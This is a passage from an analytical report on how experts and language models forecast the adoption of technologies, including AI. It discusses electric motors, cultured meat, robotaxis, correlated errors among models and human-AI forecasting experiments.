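Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), an essay by the economic historian Paul David, reports that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from long rotating shafts, and an owner who simply replaced the steam engine with one large motor gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor and laying out the building around the flow of work. That required new buildings, and owners were reluctant to scrap old ones that still made money.

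Electric motors show that a technology can work well for decades before most of its potential users have made the other investments it needs. They are a famous example partly because they spread slowly, so their pace shouldn't serve as a base rate for all technologies.

Predictions about cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, show the risk of confusing what is possible with what will be used. Researchers served a cultured hamburger in London in 2013, and Singapore allowed a company to sell cultured chicken in 2020. Companies and researchers published many predictions of when cheap products would reach shops, and most of those due by 2021 were wrong. The London tasting didn't test whether companies could overcome the main remaining obstacles, which were regulation and the cost of growing cells in huge quantities.

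This record probably overstates how badly a careful forecaster would have done. Companies that need investors have reason to name early dates, while skeptics rarely publish a date. The predicted outcomes may also still happen, only later. But a language model that learns about a technology from published predictions will have been trained on far more of them from optimists than from skeptics.

### From writing code to using software

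The best-measured modern case follows the effects of a technology on people who have already adopted it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

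| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. MIT Sloan quotes an economist who hears that developers do "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". A forecast of the number of new programs based on such remarks would have been far too high.

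Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing code, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, where zero would mean not at all. If both inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here to keep the example simple), the output of a stage is

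((*X*⁻³ + *H*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the output of the previous stage, *H* is human work, and both start at 1. If *X* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises to 1.24. If *X* grows without limit, output never exceeds 1.26. A forecaster who expects AI to write unlimited code could therefore be right about that and still be wrong to expect a flood of finished software.

The effect on users is smaller still. Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps grew in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps didn't attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

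The study is limited because developers chose when to adopt the tools, although the researchers found no sign that adopters were already following a different trend. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit. And the bottleneck may be easing, because autocomplete alone raised releases by only 10%. If future agents can review code as well as write it, the gap between commits and releases could shrink quickly.

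### Expert forecasts of AI use

Some forecasts of AI adoption can now be checked against outcomes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of the same name (LEAP), made by 339 experts along with superforecasters and members of the public. The table compares the experts' median forecasts for two measures of use with those for two measures of ability. All are human forecasts, with horizons of up to about five years.

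| Question | Median expert forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027, 18% in 2030 | 6.3% in spring 2026 |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips | 7% in 2027, 20% in 2030 | Roughly 0.5% to 1% in 2026, from Waymo alone |
| Score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 55% in 2027, 75% in 2030 | 94% in September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 14% in 2026, 33% in 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey |

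The figure for work hours comes from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses a quarterly national survey. The forecasts look accurate against it, but partly by luck. Panelists saw a starting figure of 2% for September 2024, so the median expert predicted that the share would double by the end of 2025 and grow ninefold by 2030. The survey team later revised its estimate to 4.1% for November 2024, and by spring 2026 the share had risen by about half. The experts started from too low a figure and predicted too much growth, and the two errors largely canceled.

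The 2030 forecast could be too high or too low. The share will be about 13% at the end of 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or about 21% if it follows an S-curve, in which the odds grow at a constant rate. The level is also much less certain than the trend, because 4.1% is only the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%.

The experts' forecast that 7% of US ride-hailing trips will be driverless in 2027 looks too high. Sherwood News reported in 2026 that the robotaxi company Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week. One LEAP panelist's figures imply about 14 million US ride-hailing trips a day, which would give Waymo about 0.5% of them. Even if the true total is half that, Waymo's share is about 1% and would have to rise sevenfold in less than two years to match the experts' forecast. The superforecasters' median of 2% looks more realistic.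 For 2030 they forecast 8%, close to the 7% that JPMorgan's analysts expect for Waymo alone.

A model that found local figures could easily give too high a forecast for the whole country. Robotaxis took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to estimates from the data firm YipitData, reported on a Russian technology site in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Costs are also easier to see once a service is running. In September, Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California, a record, but its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, according to official data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

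### Errors about use and errors about ability

The same panel's forecasts of ability were far too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the experts' 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. That test had only 15 problems, so 14% and 33% differ by about three problems. But AI also passed the 2030 forecast for FrontierMath about four years early.

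These results suggest that the experts assumed too close a link between what AI can do and how much people use it. AI became more capable than they expected, but its use at work, starting from the figure they had seen, grew more slowly than they expected. If they had known how capable AI would become, they would presumably have forecast even faster adoption and been further off. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two measures of use, and there are no final outcomes yet for 2027 or 2030.

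The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* offers some support. It reports that forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated AI but overestimated how far climate technology would develop by 2024. However, climate technologies differ from AI in many ways, so the contrast may have little to do with adoption.

There is also evidence that forecasting adoption isn't always harder. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* page grades its one-year forecasts from 2018 to 2024, counting partly correct ones as half. Forecasts about industry, including adoption and products, scored 75%, compared with 57% for all forecasts through 2025. However, the investors who made the forecasts also chose the questions and graded the answers, and a year is too short for most technologies to go from a demonstration to wide use.

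Forecasts of AI's wider effects will take longer to test. The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in another survey, most groups of forecasters expected life satisfaction to stay nearly flat until 2040 however fast AI advanced. These forecasters didn't judge AI's effects by its capabilities alone.

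Experts also changed their view of AI's overall impact only a little after a year of surprising progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards rank 7 and electricity ranks 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panelists may have sensibly distinguished what AI can do from the impact it will have, or they may have been slow to update, and nobody will know which for years.

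### "AI as normal technology" and the case for faster adoption

There is a wider dispute about how far the use of AI will lag behind its abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy as electricity did, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, adoption by individuals, and diffusion through the economy as organizations change how they work. Rapid progress in methods doesn't remove the limits on diffusion, because organizations, laws and habits change at their own pace. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill, safety requirements slow adoption further.

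One argument for faster adoption is that AI requires little new equipment. A factory owner had to buy electric motors and often a new building, whereas an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser. Several LEAP panelists made this argument, and one wrote that "your software already has AI". Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI spread at work as fast as the personal computer had, and that its overall use spread faster than the PC's or the internet's. AI could also do some of the work needed to adopt it, such as connecting old computer systems or training staff.

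Survey results seem to support both sides because "use" can mean several things. In spring 2026, 39.2% of employed American adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week. But only 6.3% of work hours involved it, and workers estimated that it saved them 2.2% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argued from earlier data that many people had tried AI but most used it for little of their working time. The two sides therefore disagree more about how quickly people come to rely on AI than about how quickly they start using it.

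Even on the stricter measure, AI is spreading quickly. The odds that AI assists a given hour of work have grown by about 35% a year since late 2024. If electric motors went from 5% to 50% of factory power in twenty years, the equivalent odds grew by about 16% a year. At the current pace, AI would assist half of all work hours by around 2035. That projection is based on a year and a half of data, and asking a chatbot for help is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory. Still, it suggests that a forecaster who applied the electric-motor timetable to AI would underestimate how quickly AI will be adopted.

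Other evidence favors the view that organizations set the pace of adoption. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared workers' use of AI with estimates of how much AI could do in their jobs. Those estimates explained only about half of the variation in use, and some people used AI for many more tasks than others who did similar work. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used surveys to show large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe. Differences between the two places' workers and firms account for an important share of this, but use was also closely linked to management practices and to whether employers encouraged it. Much the same AI is available in both places, so differences in what AI can do probably don't explain the differences in adoption.

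If AI advances far enough, measured use can become a misleading guide to its economic effects. Some LEAP panelists pointed out that AI might eliminate jobs instead of assisting workers, or finish its part so quickly that people spend most of their time on other work. The share of work hours assisted by AI could then stop rising while its economic effects continued to grow. A forecaster who treats use and effects as one question would miss this too.

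### Whether language models make this mistake

Language models may confuse what is possible with what will be used, but few studies have measured this error. Much of their training text describes demonstrations and product announcements, and far less describes products that slowly failed to find buyers, which could make their adoption forecasts too high. The text also includes many complaints about technologies that arrived late, especially driverless cars. These could make a model too skeptical when the question is only whether a technology will be demonstrated.

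Existing studies of model forecasts offer only indirect evidence about this error. In CUSP, models were better at choosing how an advance would happen than at judging whether it would, but the questions were about published results, not use. In the common cold forecast, FutureSearch's system listed persuading people to use the products as a separate requirement, so at least that rationale included adoption.

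A direct test would use the same technologies for both kinds of question. Researchers could choose a few hundred technologies in advance, including some that look likely to stall, and write questions about each stage with the same deadline. They would need to define wide use, for example as use by 50% of eligible patients. To avoid waiting ten years, they could start with products that are developed and adopted quickly, such as software features, and check later whether the results hold for slower ones. They should ask about each stage in a separate conversation, because presenting the questions together may prompt a model to make a distinction it would otherwise miss.

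A coherence check wouldn't be enough, because a model that gave every stage the same probability would pass it. Researchers would also have to compare the model's average forecast for each stage with how often technologies reached it. Suppose 80% of the technologies are demonstrated and 12% become widely used. A model that averages 90% and 22% is too optimistic about both stages but gets the difference between them right, while one that averages 60% and 40% misses most of it.

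Even that second result could have another cause, because hedging toward 50% brings any two forecasts closer together. The test needs a comparison set of questions on other subjects, with outcomes as common or rare as those in the technology questions. If the model gives clearly different probabilities to likely and unlikely events in that set, but not to the stages of a technology, hedging can't explain the failure.

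Researchers could test the model without waiting for outcomes by adding a premise to the question, as in the earlier example about fusion licensing. They could tell the model that the artificial kidney has kept a patient off dialysis for a month and ask again about majority use in 2040. With the probabilities in the earlier example, the forecast should rise by about three percentage points. If they instead tell it that regulators will not allow sales before 2041, the forecast for majority use should fall almost to zero. The forecast for a demonstration should fall much less, and only to the extent that the ban discourages research. If news about one stage repeatedly moves both forecasts by similar amounts, the model is probably treating the two questions as one.

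## Whether other models and human partners correct these errors

A second forecaster can correct a reasoning error only if it doesn't make the same error. Suppose three models all interpret "a commercial fusion plant" as one that undercuts gas, and forecast 2%, 3% and 4%. If the question's looser wording justifies a forecast of 30%, their average of 3% is no improvement. If one model had interpreted the question correctly and forecast 30%, the average would still be only about 12%, but the disagreement might prompt someone to check the resolution criteria.

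### When averaging helps

Averaging removes the errors that forecasters make independently and keeps the ones they share. If *n* forecasters make errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average's error is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The variance of the average error is σ²/*n* when errors are independent, so ten forecasters cut it to a tenth, but it stays at σ² when errors are perfectly correlated. In general, the group is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, by the same formula used earlier to reduce a hundred correlated questions to nine.

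| Correlation of errors | Value of 3 forecasters | Value of 10 forecasters | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula leaves out bias, the tendency to be too high or too low on average. If every forecaster is 10 percentage points too high on average, so is the group. The correlation doesn't reflect this bias because its calculation first subtracts each forecaster's average error.

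### How similar the errors of different models are

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Some answers had probably leaked into the training data, but removing the 27% of questions where this seemed likely raised the mean to 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise", equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. The standard formula gives 1.2 for three models, and 1.3 is the upper limit for any number of models with this mean correlation.

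Spiro's measure of error exaggerates how much the models' mistakes have in common. It defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, which adds the forecaster's mistake (the forecast minus the true probability) to the gap between the true probability and the outcome. That gap is the same for every forecaster. Suppose each event on a list has a true chance of 20%, and two forecasters independently say either 5% or 35%, at random. Their mistakes are unrelated, but each error has a variance of 0.16 from the outcome and only 0.0225 from the mistake, so the correlation between their errors is 0.16 / 0.1825 = 0.88, higher than Spiro's figure.

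The Metaculus community's forecasts allow a rough correction for unavoidable error. The variance of the models' errors averaged about 0.163, of which about 0.125 was shared. On the same questions, the community had a Brier score of 0.084. If its forecasts were as good as possible, all of that 0.084 was unavoidable, and subtracting it from both figures leaves 0.041 of shared error out of 0.079, a correlation of about 0.5. On this estimate, three models together reduce avoidable error about as much as one and a half independent forecasters would. The true correlation would be higher if the community also made avoidable errors. Some of the shared error may also have come from missing news rather than bad reasoning.

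Spiro also compares the models' 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but takes the human figures from earlier research. People who forecast the same yes-or-no questions would share the surprise too, so a fair comparison would need their individual forecasts on these 568 questions.

All three models gave "yes" too much probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would still give a result 11 points too high. On the 24 technology questions, the models' average forecast was 25 points too high. That is a small sample, and the questions may not have had long horizons, but this bias is the opposite of the excessive caution that Wu and colleagues reported. The models are also old and were prompted to give a number without explaining their reasoning, so the study can't show whether they made the same mistakes in their rationales.

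A test on legal questions avoids the problem of surprise, because the right answer is already fixed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one. Legal questions are very different from forecasts, but the result makes it plausible that models also misread a question's wording in the same way.

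Newer models may not make more independent errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. It also describes a study in which taking the median of 30 attempts by the same model helped weak models a lot but did not help the strongest ones. Still, different models check each other better than copies do. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), accuracy improved when three different models reviewed each other's forecasts, but not when the three were copies of one model.

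### Whether weighting the models helps

If some models make less typical errors than others, a weighted average might do better than a plain one. Douven (2026, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*) collected forecasts on 254 play-money market questions from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, none of which could search. On the 94 questions that resolved after all the models' knowledge cutoffs, the plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than forecasting 50% every time. An average with weights learned from 160 older questions scored 0.241, better than any single model.

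Douven finds that a model's weight depended more on how unusual its errors were than on how accurate it was, and takes this as evidence that the method exploits diversity. Diversity may explain part of the gain, but much of it may have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. Setting every forecast to 50% would have improved the score from 0.313 to 0.25 without using any diversity, and the weighted forecast beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions.

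Learned weights also need known outcomes, which models' ten-year forecasts don't yet have.

### Whether human crowds drifted toward the models

People can correct models' errors only if they keep making their own judgments. Spiro looked for signs that Metaculus forecasters had started to follow models after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For 179 questions open at the time, Spiro compared the community's forecast from before that month with its forecast from February 2023 or later.

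The community had moved slightly toward the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20). But it had also moved toward the eventual outcomes, as informed forecasters should, and these tended to lie in the same direction as the models' forecasts. After Spiro controlled for the outcomes, a 10-point gap between the community and the models was associated with only 0.2 points of movement toward the models (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7), which is consistent with no influence.

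This is weak evidence that people stayed independent. If the influence was as small as estimated, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The models whose forecasts Spiro used also didn't exist in early 2023, so no one could have copied them. Metaculus forecasters are also more skilled than most people who ask a chatbot about the future.

Spiro's last analysis raises the possibility that people and models make the same errors without copying each other. Before ChatGPT, the community was most biased on much the same subjects as the models (a correlation of 0.87). On technology, both groups' forecasts were 25 points too high. Spiro suggests that models learned these biases from human writing. But the comparison covers only five subjects, and only 16 of the earlier questions were about technology. Both groups were also judged against the same outcomes, so if several promising technologies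 happened to fail, both would look too optimistic.

### Combining a model with a crowd or a market

A model can improve a crowd's forecast even when it is less accurate than the crowd. Suppose a crowd's forecasts typically miss the true probability by 10 percentage points, a model's forecasts miss by 20, and the errors are independent. The best blend gives the model a weight of 20% and has a squared error of 0.8² × 0.01 + 0.2² × 0.04 = 0.008, a fifth less than the crowd's 0.01. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the model would be zero.

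*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) gives the general rule for combining a model's forecast with the crowd's. Let *d* be the model's forecast minus the crowd's, and *e* the crowd's forecast minus the outcome. The best weight for the model is −E[*de*] / E[*d*²], where E means the average over questions, and this weight improves the Brier score by E[*de*]² / E[*d*²]. The model therefore helps if it tends to be lower than the crowd when the crowd is too high, and higher when the crowd is too low. The size of the disagreement doesn't by itself determine whether the model helps.

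The test used 4,974 resolved questions from markets, forecasting crowds and data series such as economic statistics, and four older models that could not search. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, clearly worse than 0.0757 for the existing forecasts after recalibration. The combination scored 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35%. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was about as large, but the confidence interval included zero.

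The models helped most where few people had forecast. Their combined weight was about 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Long-horizon technology questions often attract few forecasters, so it might make sense to give models more weight on them. But the study estimated its weights from thousands of known outcomes, and a model that is useful in a market with few participants about next month's news may not be useful in one about 2040.

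Showing the model the existing forecast first roughly halved the gain. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) similarly found no measurable benefit from including the human forecast in the prompt. It therefore makes sense to ask a model for a second opinion before telling it your own forecast.

Bridgewater's system gives a similar result with a stronger model. On busy markets, the system was less accurate than the market price, but Alur and colleagues beat the price by blending the two. Adding the price didn't help on the ForecastBench market questions, where the system was already more accurate than the price. If the blend on busy markets was a weighted average of probabilities, the three scores imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the system's errors and the market's. That is as high as the correlation Spiro found among models, and the blend still helped,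 so a correlation this high doesn't rule out a useful second forecast.

Nobody read the model's reasoning in any of these combinations. The gain came from information or judgment that only one of the forecasts contained, and the formula can't show whether it was information or judgment.

### People with an AI assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trial. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of December, including a stock index, migrant arrivals in Europe, the number of AI papers posted online in a month, and Bitcoin's hash rate (the computing power of its network). One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, and another could consult the same model with instructions to ignore base rates and be overconfident. The control group had a much weaker model that would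 not make forecasts.

Users of the good assistant had 24% lower average error than the control group, and users of the deliberately poor one had 28% lower error. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant, although the good assistant's own forecasts were more accurate on all six questions. The poor assistant forecast nearly six times the true number of migrant arrivals, but its users were about as accurate on that question as the control group, so they can't simply have copied its forecast.

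The Bitcoin question explains much of this odd result. Many people gave numbers far too small, perhaps because they confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price, while users of the poor assistant gave much larger ones. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers decided to exclude the question after seeing the data, but this is sensible because knowing what a hash rate is has little to do with forecasting skill.

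The trial also shows how an assistant can make individuals more accurate but the group less accurate. With the Bitcoin question removed, users of the poor assistant were individually more accurate than the control group. But their group error, which the researchers measured using medians, was 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the control group and 0.11 for users of the good assistant. This is probably because the poor assistant prevented wild guesses but pushed many people in the same wrong direction. The order was different when the Bitcoin question was included, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about groups.

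Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking through the numbers made people think harder. For the Bitcoin question, basic information seems a better explanation. They didn't compare people using the assistant with the assistant alone, so the results don't show whether people corrected its reasoning. One question was about AI research, but its horizon was less than six weeks.

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, an earlier project funded by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, tested hybrids without language models on questions about geopolitical events. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), it aimed to compare people with statistical models that extend past data, and to test whether seeing those models' predictions made people more accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues report that SAGE, a system that combined human and machine forecasts, outperformed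 its human-only baseline. The machines contributed calculations from past data, with no written reasoning for people to correct.

In a more recent pilot, reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) put 78 people into teams of three and gave 14 of the 26 teams one of four models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. Each team discussed ten Polymarket questions about business, economics and international relations, which resolved between November 2025 and January 2026, and every member made a forecast. Ming then sorted the people with AI by how they had worked, to try to separate those who deferred to the model from those who reasoned with it.

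| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Took the model's answer with little added reasoning | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | | 0.035 |

The nine people who reasoned with the model did better than any of the four models alone. According to Ming's notes, they asked what might intervene or what the market had missed, while the model supplied data. This is the most direct evidence here that people can add judgment to a model's forecast. These nine also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to take another's perspective. The nine who used the model to check a guess did worse than if they had forecast 50% every time, perhaps because the chatbot's agreement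 made them more confident.

The data have some strange features. People who took the model's answer should have scored about as well as the model, but on average they did worse than even the weakest of the four models, which scored 0.071. Ming excluded one person for a Brier score of −0.005, which is impossible and suggests a calculation error. The scores of the 35 people without AI had a standard deviation of only about 0.009, even though teams had different questions. Ming calls the results preliminary and is preparing a larger study.

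In another group of 30 people, the model asked questions and refused to give answers. Thirty percent of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main study. Those who would otherwise have copied an answer scored 0.149, no better than people without AI. Users disliked the model, rating it 1 or 2 out of 10.

Many people give an AI's forecast more weight than their own. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated how far people moved toward advice when they revised a forecast. People gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI and 0.55 each to a personal AI and a human expert, although these estimates are imprecise. When people saw advice from both AIs, they kept a weight of only 0.35 on their own first forecast. A person who starts at 30% and hears 10% from each AI would end at 17%. If both AIs made the same mistake, that person would have counted it twice.

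Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, reports on the study closest to technology. AI was better than people at predicting which new ventures would succeed. Ming cites research from the same project as an example of people with access to a capable model doing worse than the model alone. The study Smelser reports on covers the success of individual companies, which is a narrower question than whether a technology will work or spread by 2040. None of the other human-AI experiments included a long-horizon technology question.

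### Whether people still add something at parity

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI, on the grounds that models do well when data are plentiful, while people have an advantage when data are sparse and conditions are changing. Warren Hatch, its main spokesman in the piece, calls machines "backward looking by definition". The company keeps people involved in all its client work and says it hasn't found language models equal to superforecasters in that work, though it admits the sample is small.

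Good Judgment's examples concern interest rates. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets shifted toward expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop raising rates. According to the company, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Before the rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system was below 90%. The second example is unimpressive, because a forecast of 90% for an event that happens has a Brier score of only 0.01. To support the company's argument, the examples would have to compare an AI alone with an AI and a superforecaster together, and neither does.

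The opposing argument is that human help will be useful only temporarily. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where a human partner was useful for about a decade, from 1994 to 2004, before machines became much stronger than people. Ming's pilot also raises a practical concern, because most people with AI did worse than the models alone. People make the result worse when they overrule a better forecaster at the wrong moments.

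The arithmetic of averaging supports Good Judgment's view when the person and the model are equally accurate, but not if the model becomes much more accurate. If their avoidable errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts gives 25% less squared error than either forecast alone. If the model's errors are half the size of the person's, with the same correlation, the person's forecast adds nothing. Recent tournaments suggest that the best models are about as accurate as people on short questions, so a human opinion should still help there. Nobody knows how large either's errors are on technology questions about 2040.

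People don't necessarily have an advantage when data are sparse, either. Superforecasters missed the recent speed-up in AI. Their resistance to dramatic news helped them forecast interest rates, but it can cause errors when the news reflects a real change in underlying conditions. A human partner helps most with errors that people see more clearly than models do, and the evidence so far doesn't show which errors on long-horizon technology questions those are.

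### What people notice in a model's reasoning

People who build forecasting bots spend more time than most reading models' rationales. *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) reports interviews with 15 builders whose bots had won prizes in recent AI forecasting tournaments. Tournament rules prevented the builders from changing individual forecasts, so the study covers what they noticed and how they changed their bots afterwards.

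Most of the reasoning faults the builders described were concrete. One bot treated a question about whether Google's share price would rise above a certain level as settled because the price had been above it before. Another had the wrong current date and concluded that May 25 had already passed. A third misread a foreign-language website, so its builder added a fact-checking step. Builders also complained that models relied on biased sources and skipped easy checks. A person can recognize each of these mistakes before the outcome is known, and some were easy to fix.

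In the interviews, no builder described catching a bot that multiplied the probabilities of dependent steps as if they were independent, or that assumed a steady pace of change. That may be because the questions resolved within months, but the builders would also tend to miss such errors because they mostly looked closely only at forecasts that seemed strange. One checked where his bot disagreed strongly with the human community, to see whether it was being "very smart or very dumb". If the bot and the community both predict too little change, this check would not reveal the error.

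Reading all of a bot's output is largely impractical. One bot produced 10 megabytes of logs for each prediction, and another builder described searching "pages and pages of, you know, AI slop" for something useful. Software bugs could also look like ordinary bad judgment. In one bot, a bug sometimes replaced the instructions with the wrong text, but the models still answered, and nothing in the answers showed that their quality had dropped.

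Builders who copied the habits of good human forecasters often gained little. One builder's system averaged 54 forecasts per question, from six bots that each considered low, middle and high scenarios and then three variants of each. The system was among the less competitive entries in the group. The averaging formula predicts this result if the 54 forecasts mostly shared their errors, but the researchers didn't measure whether they did. The builder of one of the best bots found that "every time I try and do something fancy, it's worse". Thorough research worked better for him. In one case, his bot found that a web page's author had changed jobs, so it predicted that the page probably wouldn't change.

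One builder tested his forecasting bot on a very long-horizon question, whether humans will go extinct by 2100. He chose this question because the news rarely changes the answer much, which makes it a steady test of whether the bot still works, though not of whether the bot's probability is right.

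## What reduces the errors

Controlled tests give some support to the bot builder whose more complex methods kept making his forecasts worse. Researchers have tried dozens of ways to improve language models' forecasts, and methods that sound like careful reasoning have often had no effect or made the forecasts worse. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within months, and few of them were about technology.

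Some methods, such as averaging and recalibration, change only the final number, while others change the reasoning through instructions, research or training. A recalibration formula adjusts every 6% forecast in the same way, whether the 6% came from badly multiplying the probabilities of several steps or from a correct judgment that an invention is unlikely.

### Instructions in the prompt

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 variations on a one-sentence forecasting prompt, using four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 100 ForecastBench questions from December 2024. A second study tested longer prompts and added OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini. The table shows how selected instructions changed the Brier score. A positive change means worse forecasts.

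| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in yes | −0.014 | No |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | No |
| Split the forecast into time periods | −0.008 | No |
| Ignore initial values and assumptions | +0.001 | No |
| Split the forecast into events and combine them | +0.007 | No |
| Give new odds assuming related statements are true (second study) | +0.023 | Yes |
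| Update a starting probability with Bayes' rule | +0.030 | Yes |
| Propose five answers and pick the best | +0.033 | Yes |

The two base-rate prompts at the top did show a clear benefit in a simpler analysis. But that analysis counted four models' forecasts on the same question as separate evidence, so it probably overstated how certain the benefit was.

The event decomposition prompt asked models to estimate each event's probability and combine the estimates, "considering how probabilities compound". The result was a loss of 0.007, but it is consistent with anything from a gain of about 0.004 to a loss of about 0.018. The prompt didn't tell models to judge each event as if the earlier ones had happened, so it may have encouraged them to multiply dependent steps as if they were independent. The experiment was also a poor test of decomposition for long-horizon questions. For example, one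 question asked whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later, which involves no chain of steps.

The prompt about related statements, which superforecasters had written, comes closest to asking for conditional probabilities. It probably failed because of how models combined the answers. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, and a statement with a 10% chance of being true would raise that to 60%. The 20% already includes the possibility that the statement is true. If the event has a 15.6% chance when the statement is false, then 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 15.6% = 20%. A model that averages 20% and 60% gets 40%, which would be about right only if the statement had a 50% chance of being true. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, while no model's average across all the prompts in that study was above 45%. That fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it.

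Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, and good forecasters do something similar. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the language of Bayesian updating without doing it properly. The Bayesian prompt also pushed forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 20 percentage points, compared with 13 for the plain prompt. More extreme forecasts aren't always worse, though, since asking for step-by-step reasoning pushed them almost as far from 50% and, if anything, improved the score.

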